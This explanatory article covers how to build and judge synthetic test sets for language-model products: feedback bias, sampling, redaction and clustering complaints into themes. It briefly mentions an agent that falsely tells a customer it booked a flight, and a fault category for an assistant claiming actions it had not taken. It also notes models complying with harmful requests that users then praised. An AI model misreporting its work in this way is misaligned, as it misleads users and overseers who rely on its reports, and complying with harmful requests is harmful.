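# Synthetic test sets for language models and how well they match real use

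## What a synthetic test set is and what it can be asked to show

A synthetic test set is a collection of test questions written by a language model. Developers put the questions to a product that runs on a language model, such as a customer service chatbot or a search tool for a company's documents, and score the answers. They use the score to decide whether the product is ready for release and whether the latest change made it better or worse. How much they can rely on the score for these decisions depends on how well the generated questions match real traffic, meaning the questions and conversations that users bring to the product.

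### The parts of an evaluation suite

A hypothetical company has a support assistant, a chatbot that answers customers' questions about billing, refunds and account access. To test it, the company needs questions, a statement of what a good answer to each would contain, a way to compare the assistant's answers with those statements, and a way to add up the results. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls one question with its success criteria a "task" and a collection of tasks an "evaluation suite".

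One task for the support assistant might be: "You took my March payment twice. How do I get one back?" The expected answer can be an example of a good reply (a reference answer) or a list of criteria (a rubric). A rubric for this task might require the reply to name the time limit for refunds and link to the right form. The grader is the program that checks the assistant's reply against the expected answer. It can be a few lines of code if a simple rule is enough to judge the reply, but for free-form replies it is usually another language model with written instructions. The score is most often the share of tasks that the assistant passes.

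Graders often need the trace, which is the full record of an interaction, including the user's messages, the system's steps and its answers. Even a trace can mislead, as in Anthropic's example of an agent that tells a customer it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, so the grader has to check the database. Language models also vary from one run to the next, so developers often run each task several times. To test conversations of several turns, they may add a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer.

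The suite is synthetic if a language model writes the questions. The company might sort its customers' complaints into themes, which are named groups of similar questions or complaints. It could then give the model a few real ones from each theme as seed examples to imitate, and ask for a hundred more. If the company has no complaints yet, it can give the model its help pages and ask what a customer might want to know.

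When test queries are written from documents, each source document also serves as the answer key. In *Re-ranking and Late Interaction Drive Retrieval Quality* (2026), a comparison of search methods, a small open model wrote two queries from the abstract of each of 10,000 scientific papers. It failed on 258 papers, which left 19,484 queries. Each query's source paper counted as the one correct result, so no human judge was needed.

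Counting only the source passage as correct can distort results, because other documents may answer the same question. In *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2024) ranked 31 search systems on real queries and again on synthetic ones. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.82 when human assessors judged which passages answered the synthetic queries, and 0.86 when GPT-4 judged them. It fell to 0.16 when only the source passage counted as correct, so the drop came from the answer key rather than the synthetic queries.

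Retrieval matters for support assistants too, since many of them work by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): the system first fetches documents, say the five help pages that best match the question, and then writes its answer from them. If the right page is missing, the answer will probably be wrong, so developers score the fetching separately. A common measure is Hit@5, the share of questions whose correct source is among the first five documents fetched. *CrossModalQA* (2026), a test of retrieval across text and images, defines it for a single question q and any cut-off k:

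Hit@k(q) = 1 if the first k documents fetched include at least one correct one, and 0 otherwise.

The score is the average over all questions. If the right help page turns up in the first five results for 82 of 100 questions, Hit@5 is 0.82. This figure means little without the size of the collection. *Tell Me* (2025), a paper on a mental well-being assistant, reports a perfect 1.0 on 30 generated questions over 30 documents. Five documents picked at random from that collection would include the right one a sixth of the time. *Tell Me* calls the result a sanity check.

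### Where the practice came from

Search researchers have used test suites called test collections since the 1960s. Each consists of documents, queries, and human judgments of which documents answer which query. Artificial queries date back to at least 1973, according to Balog and Zhai's *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023). That year, Cooper simulated both queries and documents to see how the form of a query changes the number of documents a system returns. Cooper did not consider whether those documents were relevant.

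Researchers first used queries written by large language models to train search models. In *InPars*, Bonifacio, Abonizio and colleagues (2022) gave a version of GPT-3 three examples of a document with a matching question and had it write one question for each of 100,000 further documents. They then trained a search model on the 10,000 questions to which GPT-3 had assigned the highest probability. Later that year, in *Promptagator*, Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used at most eight examples per search task and added a filter that kept a generated question only if a first version of their search model ranked its source passage at the top. This filter is sensible for training data, where a bad question-passage pair does harm, but in a test set it would tend to remove the questions on which search systems fail.

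Also in 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, in which language models wrote questions to test how language models behave. Two years later, Rahmani and colleagues extended the use of synthetic data in search from training data to whole test collections. They explain that few people outside search engine companies have access to real query logs, and that queries written by experts are expensive and may still not represent what people want to know.

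### Why developers generate their questions

Product developers use synthetic test sets for much the same reasons. Microsoft's *Who evaluates the evaluators?* (2026) explains these reasons for Copilot Studio, a platform on which customers build AI agents. Microsoft and its customers rely primarily on generated data for most evaluation there, and the company's data scientists call this "an intentional design choice".

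Builders want to know how good an agent is before release, when it has no traffic. After release, compliance rules or company policy often bar them from reading their own agents' conversations, and what they can read may need filtering first. Microsoft is stricter with its own team, which uses no customer data when it validates its evaluation tools. The team works from generated sets and curated examples, some of them inspired by conversations that partner companies shared. It also needs tests for more kinds of agent than it could curate by hand. By the team's own estimate, perhaps the strongest motive for using synthetic tests is that they are easy to generate.

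Synthetic questions can cost far less than questions collected from people. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) tested a chatbot for students at the Warsaw University of Technology. A student survey collected 322 distinct questions from 89 people, while a standard Google tool generated 1,851 from the faculty's documents at what they describe as essentially no cost.

Synthetic tests can also cover failures that are rare in real use. In *What is the best approach for generating synthetic data?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) recommend generated questions when there isn't yet enough traffic, or when a known failure seldom appears in real data. If the support assistant mishandles a request that one customer in 2,000 makes, 10,000 conversations will contain about five examples of that request, while a generator can write fifty in a few minutes.

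This explains why a test can exist early and cheaply, but it gives no reason to think that the mix and wording of the questions match what users would ask. Microsoft checks whether its generated questions look natural and tries its graders on deliberately damaged answers, but neither check compares the questions with real user traffic. Anthropic warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they do not match real usage.

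Practitioners disagree about how much to rely on generated data when real conversations exist but are hard to access. *AI Evals*, a guide by Husain and Shankar, recommends generated data only as a last resort for a team whose traces contain sensitive material. The team should first look for real conversations it is allowed to read, then for experts who are allowed to see the rest, then for traces it can redact. That order seems right for a company that wants to learn about its own users. Microsoft's team is in a different position because its tools must work for agents whose conversations it has ruled out using.

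### Four claims a test set may support

Suppose the support assistant has now handled 10,000 conversations, and that someone who knows the right answers has gone through every one:

| Theme | Share of conversations | Conversations | Share correct | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 60% | 6,000 | 90% | 5,400 | 600 |
| Refunds | 30% | 3,000 | 70% | 2,100 | 900 |
| Account access | 10% | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 600 |
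| All | 100% | 10,000 | 79% | 7,900 | 2,100 |

In practice the company would not have this table, so it uses a test set to try to learn something the table would show.

A synthetic test set can show that a failure exists. For example, a generated question describes a customer who has lost her phone and cannot log in, and the assistant replies that it has sent a code to the phone. This one exchange establishes the fault, no matter who wrote the question or how few customers lose their phones, provided that a real customer could be in that situation and the grader has judged the reply correctly. The assistant may still have failures if the test reveals none.

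Software engineers call the search for such cases debug testing and contrast it with operational testing, which samples cases as they occur in use. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) credits both terms to Frankl and colleagues. According to *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), a paper about autonomous vehicles, research has found that operational testing can be better than debug testing even at finding faults.

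To show that its test covers a range of topics, the company needs a list of topics and some questions on each, for example a hundred each on billing, refunds and account access. The proportions do not matter yet, but the list does, because nobody notices that the test lacks a topic if the topic was never on the list. In the Warsaw study, the academic calendar accounted for 7.5% of the students' own questions and none of the 1,851 generated ones. Kucia and Gawlik still regard generated questions as an efficient way to check coverage, meaning whether the system can find material throughout its documents, but they object to treating these questions as a sample of future traffic.

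A synthetic test set can be used to show **that system A beats system B**. For this, it must also rank the two systems correctly, which full coverage does not guarantee. Suppose A is the assistant in the table and B is a new version that answers 80% of billing questions correctly, 75% of refund questions and 70% of account questions. On the test with a hundred questions per theme, A gets 200 of 300 right (66.7%) and B gets 225 (75%). On the 10,000 real conversations, A gets 7,900 right and B gets 7,750. A company that relied on the test would release the slightly worse assistant, because account questions make up a third of the test but only a tenth of the real conversations.

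If the generated questions are too easy for both systems to about the same degree, the systems still rank in the same order as they would on real questions. The search systems that Rahmani and colleagues examined scored consistently higher on the synthetic collection than on real queries, but the two rankings largely agreed.

**That a failure occurs at a given rate in use.** For this claim the level of the score has to be right as well as the order. The test with equal shares puts the assistant's failure rate at 33.3%, when the true rate is 21%. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes the general formula from the older field of software reliability. Let P(x) be the probability that the next request is x, and let F(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. The failure rate is then the sum of F(x) × P(x) over all possible requests.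 Grouped by theme, for the support assistant, that gives

0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.06 + 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.21.

Reliability engineers call P the operational profile. More generally, a test's target distribution is the mix of questions that its results are meant to support conclusions about. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the test's actual mix is from that target. It ranges from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no overlap.

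Even if the three shares matched, the generated questions within each theme would also have to be as hard as the real ones. The Warsaw students typed questions like "Timetable?", while the generator wrote whole sentences. Zhao adds statistical conditions, which in the simplest case are that the test draws its requests independently from the operational profile, the grader makes no mistakes, and the system does not change. If the outcomes depend on one another, 2,000 of them may contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

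Counting faults is a poor substitute for any of this. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Repairing a hundred of those would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Likewise, a generator instructed to find unusual account problems could produce a long list of genuine faults in the support assistant that cause few of the 2,100 wrong answers in the table.

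Husain and Shankar state that developers cannot use synthetic data to learn how common a failure is in production. Zhao allows that even a test designed to find failures can yield an unbiased rate if the tester knows how often each kind of case occurs in use and reweights the results accordingly. These positions differ less than they seem to, because the weights have to come from real use. Whether the estimate holds after release depends on the test's predictive validity, the degree to which its results forecast what is later observed. This is separate from construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. A test of the assistant's "helpfulness" that in fact rewards long answers would lack construct validity, however well its questions matched the traffic.

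## Collecting user feedback and seeing what it leaves out

Most companies start a test set from what users have already told them. The support assistant's customers rate its answers, write complaints and argue with it, and the company can also ask them or its own experts what they think. Each kind of feedback comes from a small and unusual group, so the company needs to know how it got that feedback before turning it into test questions.

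### Kinds of feedback

Users rate an answer with a thumbs up or down or a number of stars, and the software stores the rating with the answer's trace. A low rating shows that somebody disliked the answer but not why. Langfuse, which sells tools for storing traces, warns in its guide *Turn user feedback on AI responses into evaluation datasets* that some negative ratings are about slow replies or tone rather than correctness.

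In written complaints, users usually explain why they are dissatisfied. These complaints arrive as support tickets, emails and public posts, and a large product gets many of them. OpenAI (2025) reports receiving millions of support tickets a year. Because complaints take effort to write, they overrepresent problems that stop people from doing something.

Users also give feedback during a conversation. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts this feedback into praise and four kinds of objection: rephrasing the request, pointing out that the answer is wrong, pointing out the error and correcting it, and asking for something that was missing. A message that supplies a correction, such as "No, I meant the March payment", already contains part of an expected answer.

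Some feedback consists only of behaviour, such as editing a drafted reply before sending it, asking for a human, or closing the window. Abandoned sessions are the hardest to interpret, because a customer who leaves after an answer about refunds may have found what she needed or given up.

Interviews can bring out opinions that ratings miss. For *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) paid crowd workers to chat with one of six models and then had GPT-4o interview them about it. In the 1,206 usable sessions, participants gave an average of 4.58 stars out of 5, but their free answers were less favorable. A language model scored the general impressions in those answers from 1 (bad) to 3 (good), and the average was 1.97. The different scales don't fully explain this gap, because the order of the models also changed. A Llama model had the highest star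 rating (4.71) and DeepSeek-R1 the lowest (4.38), but DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than Llama on general impressions (2.06 versus 1.80).

Expert critiques come from people who know what a good answer looks like, whether or not they use the product. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) collected 3,853 critiques from 411 finance professionals on 520 requests for business briefings. Each expert saw three generated answers side by side, picked the best for content, for formatting and overall, and wrote what was good about the favourite and what would improve it. The experts also marked whether the request resembled their own work. Reviewing the answers to one request took them less than five minutes, far less than writing an ideal answer would.

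Ling and colleagues then had a language model revise the answers in two ways, once with the written critiques and once with only the votes. Another 100 professionals, who did not know which version was which, preferred both kinds of revision to the original favourites and rated the two about equally overall. The written critiques led to more finance-specific improvements, while the votes alone were better for finding irrelevant material to cut. A company that wants to write rubrics has good reason to pay for the comments as well as the votes. But the experts judged requests the researchers had selected, so their critiques can't be used to estimate how often customers make each kind of request.

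### How many users respond, and which ones

WandBot, a chatbot that answers questions about Weights & Biases software, is an early case with published figures. Users asked it questions in a public Discord channel and could rate its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down emoji. According to Weights & Biases' *How to Evaluate an LLM, Part 1*, users rated the answers to 30% of 872 questions, giving 187 thumbs up and 74 thumbs down. Most of the ratings came from the people who had asked the questions.

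Few products come close to that. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Users rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), and only 2% of conversations contained a rating. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) gives 0.5% to 5% as the usual range for deployed systems. WandBot may have received so much more feedback because Discord users often react to messages with emojis.

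It is also hard to predict which way the ratings will lean. Langfuse warns that they skew towards unhappy users, but 72% of WandBot's ratings were positive. Stuart Sy of OpenAI described a third pattern in a 2026 talk at a conference held by Arize, which sells monitoring tools. *Scaling User Feedback Analysis with LLM-Powered Classification and Clustering* (2026), ZenML's summary of the talk, calls this pattern a "barbell" because people respond when an answer is extremely good or extremely bad, while the large group in between does not. Arize reports that Sy asked the audience in turn who had used ChatGPT, rated a response, filed a bug report and contacted support, and that fewer hands went up each time.

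OpenAI tries to get feedback from users with less extreme reactions by having a language model look for corrections in the conversations of users who have agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. Sy said this yields two to three times as much usable feedback. ZenML points out that users who agree may differ from those who don't, so the extra feedback brings its own selection effect.

Nam and colleagues tried something similar, using a language model to judge the tone of every message that followed an answer. It marked about 7% of all turns as negative and 1% as positive, together more than 13 times the number of explicit ratings. Its labels matched those of human readers in 75% of the cases checked. Tone correlated only weakly (0.15) with whether users came back the following month. The sample excluded anyone who had made ten or fewer requests, so it misses people who tried the assistant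 a few times and gave up.

Other counts are much higher. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found explicit feedback in about 30% of chats in a standard public collection. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in about a hundred conversations and classed more than half of those messages as feedback. The figures differ partly because the studies use different definitions. Liu and colleagues count a polite request for clarification as feedback, while Nam and colleagues class it as neutral in tone. Automatic detection can also miss much of the feedback. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini search the same conversations, it found 36% of the messages that human readers had marked.

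### Whether corrections are worth collecting

Researchers disagree about how useful these corrections are. Liu and colleagues found them noisy in two public collections of conversations: WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in return for their logs, and LMSYS, whose users mostly came to compare models. Praise was also a poor guide to quality. In LMSYS, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get harmful output, and the users were encouraging a model that had complied.

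Liu and colleagues next had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had objected to, once using the objection and once using only the original request. A reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, compared the two versions. On LMSYS, it chose the version written with the objection 48% of the time when it was given the objection and 19% of the time when it was not. Training Vicuna-7B, a small model, on the rewritten answers raised its score on a test of short questions from 6.09 to 6.68 but lowered its score on a test of longer, harder questions from 26.0 to 24.5.

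In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, who had reported the 30% figure, replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the automatic judges were at fault. They first created errors whose nature they knew. They took a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions, mainly in software and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash damage each in four ways: by reversing cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, swapping one name for another, or inverting a logical condition. In one example, a command that should have deleted inactive accounts now deleted every account. Gemini also wrote a user's complaint that explained how to fix each error.

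A model then revised the 2,000 damaged answers with and without the complaint, and a stronger model checked whether the error was gone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 answers that real users had objected to:

| Answers | Model that revised them | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately damaged | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Real objections | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
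| Real objections | Qwen3-8B (smaller) | 26% | 53% |

Finally, a model compared the two revisions of each answer. In the real cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this to the judge favoring stylistic changes, which were more common in revisions made without feedback. They also suspect that models judge poorly when they can't solve the problem themselves.

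The evidence from the damaged answers is strong, because the researchers knew what was wrong with them and human annotators largely agreed with the automatic check (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For the real objections, kappa was only 0.24, so the 70% and 89% are rough figures. The title also overstates the results, because Gemini 3 Flash repaired most of the errors without feedback, and only a minority of cases needed information that only users could supply.

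Liu and colleagues measured whether feedback improved the whole answer, as judged by a model, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured whether one particular fault was gone. The second measure matters more for building tests, because a task needs a specific way to fail and a criterion for success, and a good correction supplies both. A thumbs down alone supplies much less. In a smaller trial, telling Gemini 3 Flash only that the answer was wrong raised its success rate from 86.3% to 89.7%.

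Not every correction can be used as a test. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the 48% of objections that would apply to anyone who asked the same question. The rest were personal, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan.

### From 2,100 wrong answers to 240 complaints

The support assistant gave 2,100 wrong answers in its 10,000 conversations. Suppose customers complain about 5% of the wrong answers on billing, 10% of those on refunds and 20% of those on account access. This is plausible because a customer who is locked out notices at once, while one who gets a wrong answer about an invoice may never find out.

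| Theme | Share of conversations | Wrong answers | Share that draw a complaint | Complaints | Share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 60% | 600 | 5% | 30 | 12.5% |
| Refunds | 30% | 900 | 10% | 90 | 37.5% |
| Account access | 10% | 600 | 20% | 120 | 50% |
| All | 100% | 2,100 | 11.4% | 240 | 100% |

Account access makes up 10% of the conversations but 50% of the complaints. Part of that gap exists because the assistant does worse on account questions, which account for 29% of its wrong answers. The rest of the gap, from 29% to 50%, comes entirely from differences in how likely users are to complain.

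If the company ranks its problems by complaints, it will put account access first, although refunds produce 300 more wrong answers. If it writes test questions in the same proportions as the complaints, and they are as hard as real ones, the assistant will score 57.5% instead of 79%. The company will also hear nothing about 1,860 of the wrong answers, including 570 of the 600 on billing. Detecting corrections better would reveal some of these, but not the ones that customers believed. Nam and colleagues make the same point about their own measure, which reflects what a user thought of an answer, not whether it was right.

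The company can't calculate how many answers were wrong from the number of complaints and conversations in each theme, because it doesn't know what share of wrong answers drew a complaint. For example, 120 complaints from 1,000 account conversations could mean that 600 answers were wrong and users complained about 20% of them, or that 300 were wrong and users complained about 40%.

Morandi and Viswanathan, of Cisco, describe the same problem for ratings. For each topic, a company can observe how many users gave a rating and how many of those ratings were positive, but these counts depend on three unknowns: the true quality and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. To see how much this matters, they simulated feedback on 10,232 answers from a public dataset, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth. By those scores, 62.5% of the answers were good. In the simulation, dissatisfied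 users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, depending on the topic.

The plain average of the ratings put quality at 26.2%. Weighting each topic by its true share of traffic, without modeling who responds, raised the estimate only to 36.4%, because unhappy users were still overrepresented within each topic. Morandi and Viswanathan then added rough assumptions about response rates, such as that dissatisfied users typically respond about two and a half times as often as satisfied ones. This raised the estimate to 54.8%, with a 95% interval from 37.6% to 72.0%. Wrong assumptions made the estimate worse. In a run where both groups responded equally often, this method missed by 12.5 points and the plain average by 2.5.

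### Reading a random sample beside the complaints

The company can avoid assumptions about who complains by drawing conversations at random from all its traces, rated or not, and having someone who knows the right answers read them. A sample of 200 would contain about 12 wrong answers in 120 conversations on billing, 18 in 60 on refunds, and 12 in 20 on account access. The estimated failure rate would be 21%, give or take 6 percentage points, and refunds would be the largest source of failures.

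The same sample helps to interpret the complaints. If 12 of 20 account answers are wrong, then about 600 of the 1,000 are, and the 120 complaints cover about a fifth of them. With only 20 conversations, the true failure rate for that theme could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The company can read more account conversations to narrow that range, as long as it records that it chose them on purpose and leaves them out of the overall rate.

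Complaints remain useful because a small random sample misses rare problems. A request that one customer in 2,000 makes has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 200. The company should therefore collect examples of failures from both sources but estimate frequency from the random sample alone. This only works if every record is labeled with its source. Arize recommends such labels so that nobody mistakes a burst of Reddit posts for a representative sample of users.

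Cleaning the log can bring the bias back. The WandBot team sensibly started from all 872 logged questions, not only the rated ones, then removed duplicates, near-duplicates, off-topic questions and many very short ones, which left 671. That saves money on a test meant to cover the product's features, but repeated questions show what people ask most, and the Warsaw students typed short ones like "Timetable?". A company that needs to know how often each question is asked should count the questions before it cleans the log.

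Even a random sample of traces covers only people who used the assistant, so it leaves out customers who went straight to the phone line.

### Removing identifying data

Support conversations contain names, addresses, card numbers and sometimes passwords. The company should remove these before the text reaches analysts or any model that groups or rewrites it. A model that writes test questions can copy details from its seed examples into them, and far more people are likely to see a test set than a customer's file.

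Simple pattern matching finds most card numbers and email addresses. Finding names and postal addresses takes a trained model, and a person with permission to see the originals should check a sample of the results for missed items. Replacing each item with a label is better than deleting it. "I'm Dana Fox and you charged card 4417 twice" can become "I'm CUSTOMER-1 and you charged CARD-1 twice", which still shows that both charges went to one card. When a failure depends on the form of the data, such as an apostrophe in a surname, an invented name of the same form works better than a label. Comments attached to ratings need the same treatment as the conversations.

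Arize also advises teams to set rules for which conversations they may use, how long they keep them, who has access, and which automated agents may retrieve the originals. In their interview study, Liu and colleagues obtained participants' consent to publication and told them not to share personal information.

If the company analyses only conversations whose users have opted in, it can no longer sample at random from all its traffic, as it could if it redacted every conversation instead. Where law or policy requires consent, the company can at least compare the themes and lengths of the conversations it may read with aggregate figures for all traffic. This shows some of the ways the sample differs from the whole without anyone reading the other conversations.

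## Grouping feedback into themes

The support company now has 240 complaints and a random sample of 200 conversations, all without names or card numbers. Many complaints describe the same fault in different words, so the company sorts them into themes before anyone writes test questions. A person can read 240 complaints in a day, but for 24,000 the company would need software, usually a language model combined with older methods of cluster analysis, which group items by similarity.

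### The usual procedure

In their interview study, Liu and colleagues used a typical version of this procedure to find out what participants thought of six chatbots. Simple rules removed small talk, and then a language model reduced each answer to a list of separate opinions. This helps because raw texts tend to be grouped together when they share words. "Charged twice AGAIN, what a joke" and "There seem to be two March payments on my statement" have almost no words in common, but a model can summarize both as "The customer paid twice for one month". In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote a short description of each text for the same reason when they grouped prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots.

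Another model then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. Liu and colleagues used embeddings of 1,536 numbers. With so many dimensions, most texts are about equally far apart, which makes groups hard to find. Liu and colleagues therefore used UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) to shorten each list to 5 numbers. UMAP links each text to its nearest neighbors and looks for positions in the smaller space that keep linked texts close together.

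HDBSCAN, which groups items by density, then looks for dense regions in the smaller space. It starts with all items linked together and cuts the longest links first, splitting the data into smaller and smaller pieces. Items drop out when their piece has fewer members than the minimum cluster size. HDBSCAN keeps the sufficiently large pieces that hold together over the widest range of distances. The analyst doesn't have to choose the number of groups, and HDBSCAN labels items outside every dense region as "noise".

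Finally, a language model reads some items from each group and names the group. Liu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten randomly chosen items per group.

### What the settings change

The minimum cluster size has the most visible effect. Small values produce many narrow themes, some accidental, while large values merge or discard small themes. Liu and colleagues set the minimum to 5 for the opinions and 15 for the larger collection of chat messages. With 240 complaints, a minimum of 5 lets a fault become a theme once it accounts for 2% of them. A minimum of 15 raises that threshold to 6%, and 15 complaints is half of all the billing complaints.

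HDBSCAN also has a setting for how many close neighbors an item needs before its surroundings count as dense. Raising it labels more items as noise. In common software, this number equals the minimum cluster size unless the analyst changes it, so people who raise the minimum cluster size often raise both without meaning to. UMAP's main setting is how many neighbors to link. Linking few preserves fine detail but can break one theme into fragments, while linking many preserves the overall layout but blurs small themes.

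Some teams replace HDBSCAN with k-means, for which the analyst chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centers, assigns every item to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Jung and colleagues tried values from 100 to 600 and settled on 400. More groups gave more specific descriptions but left too few votes in each to tell the chatbots apart. In a Google notebook on building evaluation sets, Lee (2024) links each of 100 sample questions to its closest matches, then looks for sets of questions with many links to each other. This produces ten groups of 4 to 20 questions.

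Both of these methods assign every comment to a group. An unusual complaint goes into the nearest one, where it is harder to notice than it would be among comments left ungrouped as noise.

### Themes of topic and themes of failure

The summaries decide what kind of themes come out. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, point out that asking for a conversation's topic will group conversations differently from asking about the user's style of prompting. If the support company has a model summarize what each customer wanted, it will get topics such as billing and refunds. If it has the model summarize what the assistant did wrong, it will get themes of failure. Suppose someone sorts the 240 complaints both ways:

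| What went wrong | Billing | Refunds | Account access | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated an outdated rule or time limit | 10 | 60 | 10 | 80 |
| Sent a code to a phone or address the customer can't use | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Answered a different question | 15 | 20 | 25 | 60 |
| Claimed to have done something it had not done | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| All | 30 | 90 | 120 | 240 |

The most common fault, outdated rules, occurs in all three topics, so a company that sorted only by topic could mistake it for three separate problems. Topics are also too broad to guide a test writer, who might know only that refunds go badly and write a hundred refund questions that the assistant answers well. If the writer also knows that the assistant states an old time limit, they can write a question whose answer depends on the limit and a rubric that requires the current one. The company still needs topics to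 check coverage and later to weight results by theme size, so it should record both the topic and the fault for every item.

Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, 2026) automated the search for failure themes. They start with answers that have already scored badly. A grader model is given the request, the correct answer and the system's answer, and describes the most important error. The model then groups these descriptions. The researchers also described about 300 failures from 12 datasets by hand. GPT-4o's descriptions matched theirs in 66% of cases, compared with 31% for the smallest model they tried.

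Some of the mismatches would mislead a test writer. For one ambiguous question, both the expected answer and the system's answer were reasonable, but GPT-4o reported only that the system had left out the expected term. The models also invented faults in correct answers, which is why Chirkova and colleagues analyze only answers that scored badly. When asked for several faults per answer, GPT-4o tended to list three every time.

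The themes can still be useful. In a trial on questions about dates, the largest theme in the first report was 29 correct answers that the scoring rule had marked wrong. The system had given the right letter followed by the date, but the rule accepted only the letter. After two rounds of changes based on such reports, the score rose from 4% to 62%. Part of that gain came from fixing the answer format rather than the reasoning. A topic theme called "dates" would not have identified either the format problem or the reasoning problem.

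### Adding themes one at a time, or by hand

Chirkova and colleagues group the descriptions without embeddings. Their model reads one description at a time, along with the list of themes so far, and either adds the description to an existing theme or starts a new one with a name and a short definition. *Dynamic Surveys* (Lei, Ladenburg and colleagues, 2026) does much the same with survey answers as they arrive, except that one answer can join several themes. When a student asked about both company culture and job interviews, the model added the answer to an existing theme on work environments and started a new one on interviews. This suits complaints that mention two faults, but the theme counts then add up to more than the number of complaints. In both methods the first few items shape the list of themes, so it is worth repeating the run with the items in a different order.

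To compare methods, Chirkova and colleagues measured how closely each one reproduced the groups that human annotators had made. They used the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is based on pairs of items. Two groupings agree on a pair if both put the two items together or both keep them apart. If R is the share of pairs on which they agree and E is the share expected by chance, then

ARI = (R − E) / (1 − E).

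Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Suppose one run splits ten complaints into two groups of five, and another run moves one complaint, making groups of six and four. The runs agree on 36 of the 45 pairs of complaints, so R is 0.80. E is 0.50, so the ARI is 0.60.

The researchers ran the comparison on the real failures and on larger synthetic sets, for which GPT-4o had reworded a fixed list of faults many times:

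| Method | ARI, real failures | ARI, synthetic failures |
|---|---|---|
| One item at a time, GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| All items in one prompt, GPT-4o | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| One item at a time, Qwen-2.5-7B (smaller) | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| All items in one prompt, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| k-means | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.01 | 0.13 |

On real failures, no method came close to matching the human groups. Some of the shortfall comes from the earlier step, since every method worked from GPT-4o's descriptions and a third of these didn't match the annotators' own. People can also reasonably group the same items differently. Chirkova and colleagues conclude that the automatic reports resemble human ones. That seems fair for many of the theme names, but much less so for which items were assigned to each theme. For example, in a task that involved rewriting insulting sentences, the annotator counted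 six refusals and GPT-4o counted two.

The comparison puts HDBSCAN at a disadvantage. Most of the real datasets had between 9 and 38 failures, which is very few for a method that looks for dense regions. The researchers also gave k-means the correct number of groups, while HDBSCAN had to find it. Putting all the failures into one prompt is the simplest method and did well on small sets, but GPT-4o's ARI on synthetic failures fell from 1 with 100 items to 0.05 with 1,000. Newer models can probably handle longer lists, though a company should test that on items whose groups it already knows.

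To code feedback by hand, a person reads each item, notes what went wrong and then sorts the notes. This is probably the best method for 240 complaints. It takes a day or two, and an employee knows things that a model may not, such as which refund limit applied in March. With 24,000 complaints, the company could code a random 200 by hand and compare the results with the software's groups. Two people should code some of the same items separately, since the software can't be expected to agree with either of them more than they agree with each other.

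Many projects mix the two approaches. Jung and colleagues had a model arrange their 400 groups into broader categories. Some categories were much more general than others, so they corrected the result by hand, adding 10% of the higher-level categories and moving 13% of the groups.

### Themes in Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio has a feature, which Microsoft still labels a preview, that automatically groups users' questions into themes. Once an agent has received at least 50 questions in seven days that call for a generated answer, the software suggests up to ten themes for that week's questions. It assigns new questions to themes daily and refreshes its suggestions weekly. A question can belong to several themes, and questions that don't fit any go into a theme called "Unclassified". For each theme, the agent's builder sees the number of questions, the share that got an answer, the quality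 of a sample of answers, and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

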